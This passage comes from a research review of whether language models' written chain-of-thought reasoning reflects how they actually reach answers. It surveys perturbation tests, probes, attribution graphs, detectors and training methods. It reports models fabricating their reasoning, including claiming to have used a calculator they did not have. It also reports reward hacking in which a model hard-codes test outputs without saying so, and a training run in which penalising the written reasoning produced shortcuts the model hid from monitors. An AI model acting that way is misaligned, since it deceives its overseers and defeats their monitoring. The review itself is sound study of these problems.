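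METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, raises a similar objection in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It proposes treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad for tasks that require planning or remembering intermediate results. If a model can't solve a problem without writing those results down, they have to appear in some form. A low mention rate on easy multiple-choice questions is therefore weak evidence of how much a reader could learn from the model's work on a hard problem. It does show that the reader can't assume the text includes every influence on the answer, such as an opinion in the prompt or a pattern in the demonstrations.

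The test also requires models that follow the cues. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) reported that the model used the cues much less often than earlier models, and in some settings hardly at all. This is good for accuracy but leaves few switched answers from which to calculate a rate.

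## Whether the answer depends on the written steps

Hint tests look for influences that the reasoning leaves out. They don't show whether the steps a model did write helped to produce its answer. The model can use the results in those steps, or it can get the answer directly from the question, in which case the steps are decoration. If $q$ is the question, $c$ the chain of thought and $a$ the answer, then

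$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_c P(c \mid q)\,P(a \mid q, c)$$

The last factor contains $q$ as well as $c$ because the question is still in the prompt when the model answers. The steps have no effect on the answer if this factor is the same for every $c$. If it depends only on $c$, the question affects the answer only through the steps. Many real answers probably fall between these two cases.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls a chain of thought necessary if altering it changes the answer. A necessary chain can still leave out something in the prompt that affected the answer, so necessity is only one part of faithfulness.

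### Four changes to one chain of thought

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues altered a model's written steps to test whether its answer depended on them. They used a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model and eight multiple-choice datasets, and sampled 100 chains of thought for each question.

In one AQuA question, 30% of an invented people, the Huhulians, own at least one TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model has to say what share of all Huhulians own at least four. It restated the two percentages, multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 to get 7.2%, and chose option D. The four tests change that chain like this:

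| Test | What replaces the original steps | Result that would count against the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Only the first sentence or two | The model still chooses D, so the rest wasn't needed |
| Added mistake | "24%" becomes "20%", and the model continues from there | The model still chooses D, so it may be ignoring the steps |
| Paraphrase | Another model rewords the opening steps, and the original model continues | Accuracy falls, so the wording carried information that its meaning didn't |
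| Filler | A row of dots | Accuracy rises above that of an immediate answer, so the model can do useful work it doesn't write down |

With the mistake added, the model calculated 20% of 30%, got 6%, and chose option C, 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues give this as an example of the model choosing the option closest to its result. But the correct answer, 7.2%, was the closest option by a small margin, and the altered steps led the model away from it.

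For the first two tests, they cut the chain or added a mistake at each point and recorded how often the answer still matched the original. The score is the area over the curve of these match rates, which is roughly one minus their average. A score of 0 means the answer never changed. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Dataset | Early answering | Added mistake | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps |
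|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exam subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

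Writing steps changed the answer less than 10% of the time on the three science datasets and more than 60% of the time on AQuA.

A model's answers can depend on the written steps even when the steps barely improve accuracy. LogiQA has the second-highest scores for dependence, but steps raised accuracy on LogiQA by only one point. The steps must have turned right answers into wrong ones almost as often as the reverse.

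Paraphrasing hardly changed accuracy, which is evidence against a hidden code in the wording. Filler didn't help this model, but some newer models gain several points from it. Brauer and colleagues also showed that the filler positions can hold information that determines the answer. When they copied the stored internal states at those positions from one problem to another, the model's answers changed accordingly.

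### Larger models depended less on their steps

Lanham and colleagues compared model sizes using only their simplest measure, how often the answer with written steps differs from the answer without them. A 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one on seven of the eight datasets. On six, it changed its answer more often than any other size, including smaller models. Those smaller models gained little or no accuracy from the steps, probably because they couldn't use them well.

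Addition problems gave the clearest pattern, because the researchers could set the difficulty by asking for the sum of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. Answers with and without written steps were the same more often when the model was larger and when there were fewer numbers to add. So how much a model depends on the steps seems to come from how hard the task is for that model, not just the task itself.

Comparable figures for recent models are scarce. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) tried early answering on 100 GSM8K problems and found that steps changed the answer 54% of the time for GPT-5.2 and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures are hard to trust, because the test scores each chain separately. Sampling five chains per problem instead of one should therefore leave the rate about the same, but for Claude Opus 4.5 it rose to 89%. Both models also scored only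 78% on GSM8K, where the older GPT-4o scores above 92%. A fault in extracting the answers would explain both results.

### What the tests can't show

If a model gives the same answer after a mistake is inserted into its steps, it may have detected the mistake and worked around it, so the unchanged answer doesn't prove that the steps had no effect. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests for this by inserting errors such as "3 + 4 = 6" into a model's reasoning and checking whether the continuation recovers. A model that recovers has processed the calculation closely, but a test that looks only at the final answer would count this as independence from the steps.

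The model may also be able to reach the same answer in two ways. Suppose it can reach D either through its written multiplication or directly. If the steps are cut, it can still reach D directly, so the answer stays the same even if the model used the written result in the original run. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) therefore distinguishes whether a model needs its steps from whether wrong steps constrain what it writes next.

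Even if editing the written steps changes the answer, the model may only be copying the last answer it sees. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tested this with Qwen 2.5 3B on GSM8K. The researchers took 147 chains that had reached the right answer, kept the correct steps, and replaced the final line with a wrong answer. The model gave that wrong answer about 69% of the time, so in those cases its answer depended on the text but not on the reasoning in it.

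Even when a model uses more than the last line, it may not follow the steps as a connected argument. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026), shuffling the sentences of a chain barely changed accuracy for eight model configurations on three datasets. Shuffling individual words lowered accuracy substantially, but shuffling them in intact blocks of three recovered much of the loss. The models seem to have relied more on short stretches of text, such as a phrase that connects two facts, than on the order of the steps.

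Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no separate way to see how the model reached its answers. Each of their four tests can rule out one way the written steps could be unfaithful, but passing all four would not establish that the steps were a true account of that process.

### Answers that are readable before the reasoning ends

Researchers with access to a model's parameters can look for the answer in its hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent each token in each layer. They do this with a probe, a small classifier trained on those numbers. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which of four options a reasoning model would eventually choose.

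A probe that saw only one token's hidden state did little better than chance, so they used one that combines all the tokens written so far:

$$\bar{h} = \sum_{t} \alpha_t h_t \qquad\qquad P(\text{option}) = \text{softmax}(W\bar{h})$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state at token $t$. The probe learns how to set the weights $\alpha_t$, which determine how much each token counts, and the matrix $W$, which turns the weighted hidden states into scores for the options. The softmax converts those scores into probabilities. The probe was trained on reasoning cut off at random points, so it could make a prediction at any point in a new response.

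Boppana and colleagues compared the probe at each point with early answering and with a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text so far and reported whether it indicated an answer. If the probe can predict the final choice long before the monitor can, the model is writing as though the answer were still undecided. They call this performative reasoning.

On MMLU, the probe and early answering were accurate from the start for both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA's hardest questions, all three methods were much less accurate at first and improved gradually. The table shows how much faster, on average, the probe's accuracy rose than the monitor's. A value near 0 means both rose at about the same rate.

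| Model | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

Two of R1's answers on MMLU show the difference. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe gave R1's final choice over 90% probability before the first step, but R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python 3, the probe's initial prediction was the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38, R1 wrote that the two versions differ, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

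The probe's results also depended on model size. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output, the probe started near chance on MMLU and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning, while for the full R1 it was accurate almost immediately. This agrees with the 2023 result on model size, which came from older models and a different method.

Boppana and colleagues also counted the steps where R1 backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realisation. In their abstract, they say that these occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's prediction shifts a lot, but their counts show a weaker pattern. Such steps made up 2.0% of all steps in responses where the probe was confident throughout and 4.5% in the others, so many apparent second thoughts occurred when the answer was already predictable. Within a response, their timing had no consistent relation to shifts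 in the probe's prediction.

Stopping R1 on MMLU once the probe reached 95% confidence cut token use by 68% and kept 97% of the original accuracy. Most of the text after that point therefore did little for accuracy on these questions, though the small loss suggests that some of the checking was useful.

A probe shows that information is present in the hidden states, but not that the model uses it. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), classifiers scored 0.20 higher at detecting faulty reasoning from hidden states than from the text, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the researchers couldn't use the signal to improve the reasoning, and concluded that it did not cause the model's behaviour. This limitation matters less for Boppana and colleagues' main claim, because the probe agreed on MMLU with early answering, in which the model itself has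 to produce the answer.

Some reasoning models don't settle on an answer at the start. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) found that models trained on a stronger model's reasoning often changed their first answer, even on common-sense and analytical questions, where writing out steps usually improves accuracy only slightly.

### Tracing a calculation inside the model

Probes can find an answer but can't show how the model produced it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to trace this process in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first trained a more readable substitute for parts of the network, built from 30 million features that often correspond to recognisable concepts, such as "Texas" or "a number ending in 5". Each graph shows which features influenced which others in producing a particular output. To check a graph,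 they suppressed some of its features in the original model and measured whether the output changed as predicted.

For 36 + 59, one group of features computed an approximate sum near 92, while another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they produced 95. The model gave its mistaken account of how it did the sum after answering, so that account is weak evidence about steps written before an answer.

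Three other cases do involve such steps:

- **A calculation that matched.** The model had to find the square root of 0.64 as part of a problem. The graph showed it computing the square root of 64, and it wrote the corresponding step.
- **An invented calculation.** The model had to find the cosine of 23423, which it can't do directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph contained no sign of a real computation.
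- **A calculation in reverse.** This was the trigonometry problem with the hint of 4, which used the same cosine. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model divided the user's 4 by 5 to get 0.8. (In radians, the cosine is about 0.755.)

Changing the user's suggested answer is a good check on this interpretation. In the cosine problem, the model's steps always led to whatever answer the user suggested, but in the square-root problem, the model always found 8 as the root of 64, regardless of the suggestion.

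These cases show that written arithmetic can match the model's computation and can also be fabricated, but they don't show how often either happens. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their examples from those. The graphs describe an imperfect substitute model, and they don't explain why the original model attended to the user's answer. The conclusion about the calculator case rests on finding no computation, and the researchers may have missed one.

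### Which steps change the outcome

A chain of thought can contain a few steps that matter among many that don't. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* measures the importance of each step by resampling. Before and after every step, the model continues the response 50 times, and the researchers count how many continuations reach the original final answer. If $V_t$ is that share just before step $t$, the step's advantage is

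$$A_t = V_{t+1} - V_t$$

A step counts as consequential if it very probably changed the chance of reaching the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. In one geometry problem, two steps begin by raising the possibility of an error. The first had no effect, but in the second the model found a wrong sign in a point's coordinates, which raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

Consequential steps were rare. On the main set of mathematics problems, they made up 1.8% of the steps Qwen3 1.7B wrote with its reasoning mode off, and a smaller share with it on. Responses to the hard AIME problems almost always contained at least one consequential step, while fewer responses to GSM8K problems did.

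These steps are hard to identify from the text, especially in responses with correct answers. The researchers trained language models to pick them out and checked the 0.5% of steps that each model ranked highest. In responses with wrong answers, the stronger models were right about 55% to 60% of the time, close to the best that the noisy measurements allowed. In responses with correct answers, they were right only 8% to 16% of the time, when about 72% was possible.

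But a step with no advantage may still contribute to the answer. Suppose a model adds eight numbers in writing and never makes a mistake. Every continuation from every point reaches the right total, so no step has an advantage, yet the model might fail if it had to answer without writing the steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* makes the same point with a logical expression whose parts the model always evaluates correctly.

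This undermines one of the paper's conclusions. With reasoning on, the share of responses in which the right answer was likely from the first step to the last rose from 24% to 61%. The researchers take this to mean that more problems are effectively solved before the response begins. But the continuations include all the reasoning the model has yet to write. A high value at the start therefore means that the model reliably solves the problem when it can write steps, and that is just as likely if it needs every step.

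The measurements also come from small models of up to 8 billion parameters. The researchers tested reasoning mode only on the smallest and left out responses with more than 600 steps.

### Detecting unfaithful reasoning from hidden states

If unfaithful reasoning leaves a pattern in the hidden states, a classifier might detect it without any change to the prompt or the steps. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, built one called VERITAS:

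1. A method called the Jacobian lens translates a hidden state into the words that it makes the model more likely to produce later.
2. VERITAS divides each chain of thought into five equal phases. It compares faithful and unfaithful chains for the same question, and finds the words most associated with the faithful ones at each layer and phase.
3. For a new chain, it measures how strongly the hidden states match those words, where the matches occur, and how they change from one layer or phase to the next.
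4. A simple linear classifier combines these measurements into a verdict.

The researchers tested it on 1,304 chains labelled by experts and on 1,016 chains from the BonaFide benchmark. Every BonaFide chain follows a misleading hint and counts as faithful only if it acknowledges the hint. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracy on faithful chains and the accuracy on unfaithful ones, averaged over five datasets. Guessing gives 0.5.

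| Method | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reading the text | 0.575 | 0.502 |
| Best other method | 0.655 | 0.644 |
| VERITAS | 0.749 | 0.737 |

The language models that read the text had only 7 and 8 billion parameters, so the first row doesn't show how well a strong model would do. On BonaFide, VERITAS beat an ordinary probe on the last token of the chain by only 3 points with Qwen3 (0.852 against 0.819).

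Early answering scored 0.537 and 0.522 on BonaFide, barely better than guessing. This makes sense because an answer can depend heavily on the written steps even when those steps omit the hint that shaped them. Early answering scored higher on TruthfulQA, 0.722 and 0.660, where experts judged whether the reasoning really supported the answer.

The study's main weakness is that, in most cases, the hidden states don't come from the model that generated the chain. More than ten models generated the chains, but Wang and colleagues fed every chain through Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the states of those two. These states can't contain what the original model computed but left out of the text. VERITAS may work by recognising features of the text that go with unfaithful reasoning, which would still be useful but would not reveal the original computation. On BonaFide, the label itself depends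 on whether the text acknowledges the hint.

The classifier also lost accuracy when applied unchanged to another of the expert-labelled datasets, where it kept 88% to 90% of its balanced accuracy. A score of 0.72, for example, would fall to about 0.64, losing more than a third of its lead over guessing.

### When a task requires the steps

Much of this evidence supports METR's argument that written reasoning is more informative on problems that a model can't solve without it. Answers depended more on the steps when models had more numbers to add, R1's written reasoning on GPQA indicated its answer about as early as the probe did, and steps that affected the answer were more common on AIME than on GSM8K.

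Accuracy scores give a minimum for how often the steps are needed. If a model gets a share $p_0$ of problems right without steps and $p_1$ with them, at least $p_1 - p_0$ of the problems were solved only with steps. As a share of its correct answers, that is

$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

In the 2023 experiments, writing out steps raised accuracy on AQuA from 28% to 43%, so at least about 35% of the correct answers given with steps needed them. On ARC Easy, accuracy was 96% with or without steps, so possibly none of the correct answers needed them.

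Difficulty makes the written steps more trustworthy only when the model fails without them and succeeds with them. If a task is too hard even with steps, the model has no real solution for the steps to describe. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, couldn't work out the cosine of 23423 with or without steps. It reasoned backwards from the user's answer and claimed to have used a calculator it didn't have.

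That range also differs between models. On GPQA, a probe still predicted GPT-OSS-120B's answer before the model's text revealed it, but a probe on R1 did not. Newer models may not need written steps for tasks that once required them, so each new model has to be tested without steps.

Even within that range, the written steps may not be the only influence on the answer. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) notes that selecting hard problems, or problems where altered steps change the answer, doesn't prove that the model relied on the written steps alone or that it wrote down everything relevant. For example, a model might need to write out a long calculation to compare two options, but start with one of them because a user suggested it. Every line of the calculation could be necessary and correct without showing why the model considered that option first.

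## Attempts to make written reasoning more faithful

If a user's suggestion can shape a calculation without appearing in it, one remedy is to have the model calculate in a context without the suggestion. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compared this approach with ordinary chain of thought in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. They tested one Anthropic model, with the same base as Claude 1.3, on 300 questions each from HotpotQA, StrategyQA, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA. All the prompts had demonstrations built from the same 14 questions.

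### One context or several

In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model writes subquestions and their answers in one continuous text. For example, to answer whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, it writes and answers a subquestion about when The Shins formed (1996), then one about when Paramore formed (2004), and answers yes. The whole prompt stays in the model's context throughout, including anything the user has said about the answer.

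Factored decomposition can use the same subquestions but answers each one in a separate context:

1. **Decompose.** The model reads the original question and lists subquestions.
2. **Answer separately.** A new context contains one subquestion, such as "When was the band Paramore formed?", along with general instructions and demonstrations. Nothing in it reveals that the user wants to compare two bands.
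3. **Update the list.** Some subquestions depend on earlier answers. To find the maiden name of the wife of the NBA's record scorer, the model first needs to know who the player is. Once it has his name, it writes the name into the next subquestion. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model signals that it has enough information.
4. **Recompose.** The model reads the original question again, now with all the subquestions and their answers, and chooses an option.

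Radhakrishnan and colleagues measured accuracy and adapted three of the earlier tests, which cut the reasoning short, insert a mistake or add a misleading cue. These are averages over the four datasets:

| Measure | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
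| Answers that changed after a mistake (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy with a misleading cue (points) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Writing subquestions in a single context tripled the share of answers that changed after a mistake. Using separate contexts added only 4.9 percentage points. The format may explain part of the increase. Changing Paramore's date to 1994 directly reverses the answer, while a mistake in a paragraph of prose may concern a detail that the answer doesn't need.

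Even with factored decomposition, many mistakes had no effect. Radhakrishnan and colleagues judged that over two-thirds of the altered samples contained errors that should almost certainly have led to a different answer. If that proportion holds for factored decomposition, at most about half of those errors did so:

$$\frac{33.6}{66.7} \approx 0.50$$

The model may have noticed and corrected some of the others, since it wrote the rest of the reasoning after each mistake.

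### Resisting a cue without reporting it

The misleading cues produced a different ranking. The average in the table combines two cues, and splitting it shows where the difference comes from. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Method | User suggests a wrong answer | Every demonstration's answer is (A) |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations without reasoning | −16.6 | −7.1 |
| Chain of thought | −21.3 | −1.2 |
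| Chain-of-thought decomposition | −29.1 | −2.8 |
| Factored decomposition | −9.2 | +2.1 |

The pattern in the demonstrations had little effect on any method with written reasoning, and the 2.1-point gain is probably noise. Nearly all the difference comes from the user's suggestion. With that suggestion, subquestions answered in one context did worse than ordinary chain of thought. Isolating the subquestions therefore seems to matter more for resisting a suggestion than using them does.

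The isolation is only partial, because the suggestion is still in the context when the model chooses the subquestions and when it picks the final answer. This could account for the remaining 9.2-point loss.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues never saw the model mention either suggestive cue in the reasoning they checked, whichever method it used. Factored decomposition gave the cues fewer chances to affect the answer, but the smaller loss of accuracy doesn't mean that the model was more open about the influence that remained.

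In another experiment, users described their own views before asking about philosophy, politics or research on language processing. A model that ignored those views would disagree with the user in about 50% of its answers. The tested model disagreed in 4.7% of its answers with chain of thought and 14.7% with factored decomposition.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues did not count this as a gain in faithfulness, because the model had reasoned openly about the user's beliefs rather than hiding their influence. Factored decomposition probably reduced agreement with the user because the subquestions left out the user's views.

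Isolation can also withhold useful information, which may be why factored decomposition was 4.2 percentage points less accurate than chain of thought, a difference of about 50 questions out of 1,200. The model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense on their own, then repeated them without fixing them. In other cases, the answers to the subquestions supported more than one option, and the model picked one without giving a reason.

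How the methods rank on overall faithfulness depends partly on how one combines the tests. Radhakrishnan and colleagues rescaled the measures and took a simple average, which placed chain-of-thought decomposition above ordinary chain of thought. Giving most of the weight to the influence of users' suggestions would reverse that order. Factored decomposition did best on all three faithfulness measures, so it ranks first under any weighting.

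### What this suggests about least-to-most prompting

Radhakrishnan and colleagues cite least-to-most prompting as related work but do not test it. Like factored decomposition, it makes a separate call for each subproblem, but each call includes the facts of the problem and all earlier answers. How much a cue affects it should therefore depend on where the cue appears.

In the water-slide problem, every call includes the facts about Amy, and would also include any misleading remark placed among them. The original question appears only when the model splits the problem and when it solves the last subproblem, so a suggestion attached to that question would be absent from the calls in between.

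Even so, if a cue distorts one answer in least-to-most prompting, that answer stays in the prompt for every later subproblem. In factored decomposition, a later subquestion contains an earlier answer only if the model writes it into the subquestion.

Much like chain-of-thought decomposition, the single-pass version of least-to-most prompting that Zhou and colleagues used for GSM8K does not isolate the subquestions from one another. If the 2023 results carry over, a model prompted this way would follow a user's suggestion at least as readily as one using ordinary chain of thought.

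Least-to-most prompting may do better on tests that alter the steps. In last-letter concatenation, each answer adds one letter to the previous answer, so an early wrong letter should appear in the final answer unless the model corrects it.

### Reasoning models and the final step

No published work seems to have repeated this comparison on reasoning models, and the results may not carry over to them. At the recomposition step, a reasoning model writes its own long reasoning with the original question and the user's suggestion in its context. It could solve the whole problem again and ignore the answers from the separate contexts. A replication would need to change those answers and check whether the final answer also changed.

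Reasoning models may also leave less room for improvement. Young summarises an experiment in which QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, although the experiment tested only users' suggestions on MMLU. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* also describes reasoning models as more faithful than others but "far from perfect". It cites the 2023 experiment as evidence that faithfulness depends on how a prompt elicits the reasoning.

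### Reasoning that a computer runs

A stricter way to make the answer depend on the steps is to have other software, instead of the model, compute the answer from them. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu and colleagues, 2023), the model translates the question into a program, with subquestions in ordinary language as comments, and other software runs it. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) groups this approach with answering subproblems separately, since both change how the model reaches its answer instead of only testing the reasoning afterwards.

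For the earlier problem about Sloane's shop, where 500 customers came over three days, the program could be:

```
# How many customers came on the first day?
day_1 = 100
# How many came on the second day?
day_2 = day_1 + 50
# How many came on the third day?
day_3 = 500 - day_1 - day_2
```

The software returns 250. If the model had written `day_3 = 500`, the software would have returned 500, and a reader could have found the faulty line. For a program $c$, the probability of an answer $a$ is

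$$P(a \mid q,c) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if running } c \text{ gives } a\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The question $q$ can influence the answer only through the program, so the model can't write one calculation and use another.

This guarantee doesn't cover how the model chose the program. In the trigonometry problem from the previous sections, Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a user's answer of 4 and invented a cosine of 0.8. It could just as easily have written this:

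```
cosine = 0.8
answer = 5 * cosine
```

The software would correctly return 4, and the program would fully describe the multiplication, but it would not show that the 0.8 came from the user's suggestion. A reader would have to check the value independently or compare the program with one the model wrote without the suggestion.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues note that Lyu and colleagues did not explicitly measure faithfulness. The approach also works only if the problem can be written in a form that software can run, and Young points out that this isn't feasible for open-ended reasoning. For arithmetic and formal logic, however, Sprague and colleagues found that software usually carried out a plan more accurately than the model did in writing.

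### Three measures of information flow

Researchers can also train a model to rely more on its written reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* treats this as a question of how information gets from the prompt $P$ to the answer $A$. It can go through the chain of thought $C$, or it can bypass the chain. The paper sets three conditions for a faithful chain:

- **Sufficiency:** the chain contains enough information to determine the answer, so the entropy $H(A \mid C)$ is low.
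- **Completeness:** someone who has read the chain would learn almost nothing more about the answer from the prompt, so the mutual information $I(P;A \mid C)$ is close to zero.
- **Necessity:** altering the chain changes the answer.

To measure sufficiency, the researchers had a different model predict the answer from the chain alone and used the entropy of its prediction. If the chain ends with "15 / 5 = 3", that model will give one answer nearly all the probability, and the entropy will be near zero. If the chain contains only a remark that the options need careful thought, the model may give four options equal probability, for an entropy of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$.

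For completeness and necessity, they calculated how sensitive the answer was to a small change in each token's embedding. If $g_t$ is the sensitivity to token $t$, the two scores are

$$\text{reliance on the prompt} = \frac{\sum_{t \in P} g_t}{\sum_t g_t} \qquad\qquad \text{reliance on the chain} = \frac{\sum_{t \in C} g_t}{\sum_t g_t}$$

The sums in the denominators cover the prompt, the chain and the answer. The two scores are closely linked, because a larger share for one leaves less for the other. They also add up sensitivity over all tokens, so a longer chain may score higher for reliance just because it has more tokens.

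The researchers checked the measures on GPQA questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. According to four language models acting as judges, Qwen3 8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases, and a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output in 54.3%. The entropy and sensitivity measures also ranked Qwen3 as more faithful. But another measure of necessity, based on how much the answer probabilities shifted when the model couldn't see the chain, ranked the other model as more faithful.

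This is limited support, because the test compared only two models and any measure would have an even chance of ranking them correctly.

### Training the model to use its reasoning

The training methods in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* start from ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers left the model's solutions and the rewards alone and changed only the update to the parameters that makes rewarded solutions more likely:

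- **Update mask:** while computing the update, the answer's tokens can't attend directly to the prompt.
- **Gradient mask:** the answer can still use the prompt, but the update can't strengthen that direct connection.
- **Chain-of-thought gradient:** only the positions in the chain of thought contribute directly to the changes in the parameters.
- **Adversarial training:** the researchers disturb the model's representation of the prompt in a way chosen to do the most damage, and the model learns to cope with this.

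They ran experiments on three tasks, two of which offered the model a shortcut during training.

In an arithmetic task, Gemma 3 1B received a professor's guess that was right 75% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to follow the guess, but the guess seldom appeared in its reasoning. All four methods made it appear much more often. The chain-of-thought gradient also gave much higher accuracy when the guess was wrong.

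The count of mentions may overstate how often models acknowledge the professor's guess, because any chain that contains the guessed number counts as a mention. If a model copies a guess of 42 and writes "the answer is 42" in its reasoning, the chain is counted even if it never refers to the professor.

In a further, more informative experiment on the same task, the researchers changed the guess in either the prompt or the chain and measured which change affected the answer more. With ordinary training, the answer came to depend increasingly on the prompt. With the two masks and the chain-of-thought gradient, it depended on the chain at least as much as on the prompt. This doesn't establish that the model calculated its answer in the chain, because copying a number from the chain's last line would produce the same result.

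The second task was to repair faulty code, with a reward for passing a set of visible tests. Gemma 3 4B learned to cheat by writing a table of the correct outputs for those tests. With every training method, it ended up passing nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones.

With ordinary training, the model almost never wrote the table in its reasoning and described general debugging instead. The gradient mask did not fix this, but the other three methods made the table appear far more often. A larger, 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed the same pattern.

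This makes the reasoning a better guide to the answer, though perhaps only because the model drafts its code there. In the paper's examples, the draft contains the table, but the explanation around it is still about unhandled inputs. The table is also in the final code, so someone checking for this kind of cheating could find it without reading the reasoning. The benefit would be greater for shortcuts that aren't visible in the answer.

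For the third test, the researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics problems without any hints, then added wrong hints to 1,000 new problems. The chain-of-thought gradient and ordinary training gave the same accuracy on problems without hints, and the model followed wrong hints about equally often under both methods. Among responses that followed a hint, the share that explicitly acknowledged doing so kept falling during ordinary training but stayed stable with the chain-of-thought gradient. This is the best evidence that the method affects more than the particular shortcut in the training data.

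Factored decomposition reduced the effect of a suggestion that the model never mentioned, whereas the changes to training made the shortcut easier to see but mostly left it in place. The largest model in these experiments had 12 billion parameters, and the two masks required too much computation for the mathematics experiment, so it is unclear how well these methods would work on a leading model.

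### Other training goals

Consistency training aims to remove the influence of a cue. It trains the model to give the same answer to two prompts that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the user's opinion. If $g$ adds the opinion to a prompt $x$, the goal is

$$f(g(x)) = f(x)$$

where $f$ is the model's response. A model that meets this goal has no influence from the opinion to report. However, a model that gives the same wrong answer both times also meets it, so training needs some other check on accuracy. Pres and colleagues cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more inclined to agree with users.

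Some researchers who develop training methods use the word "faithful" for a different property. In *Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2026) distinguish causal faithfulness, where the text reflects the computation that caused the answer, from observable faithfulness, where the reasoning is valid, grounded in evidence and consistent with the answer. They train only for observable faithfulness. A model could improve by that standard and still fail to mention a user's suggestion that influenced its answer.

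One method uses a reward that combines a correct answer with two signals from inside the model, one based on its final hidden state and the other on how its uncertainty about the answer changes from step to step. The method penalises sudden changes in uncertainty, including sudden drops. That could discourage unsupported guesses, but it could also penalise a step where the model corrects a real mistake.

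### Penalising what the model writes

It might seem simpler to read the reasoning during training and penalise any mention of cheating. The trouble is that the model can avoid the penalty without giving up the shortcut. Suppose that an honest attempt earns a reward of 1 with a probability of 0.6, that a shortcut always earns it, and that mentioning the shortcut costs 1. The expected rewards are then:

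| What the model does | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Attempts the task honestly | 0.6 |
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 0 |
| Takes the shortcut silently | 1 |

Training would favour the silent shortcut.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a similar case at Google, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning during a training run. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the proportion of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

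The 61% refers to how often words associated with shortcuts appeared, as Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) explains in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the same period, signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end:

| | Start | End |
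|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

By this rough estimate, the number of shortcuts the model mentioned fell by only about 10%, while the number it used without mentioning quadrupled. A developer who monitored only the written reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating much less.

In a comparable Google run, the process that assigned the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the decline in the other run. The evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.
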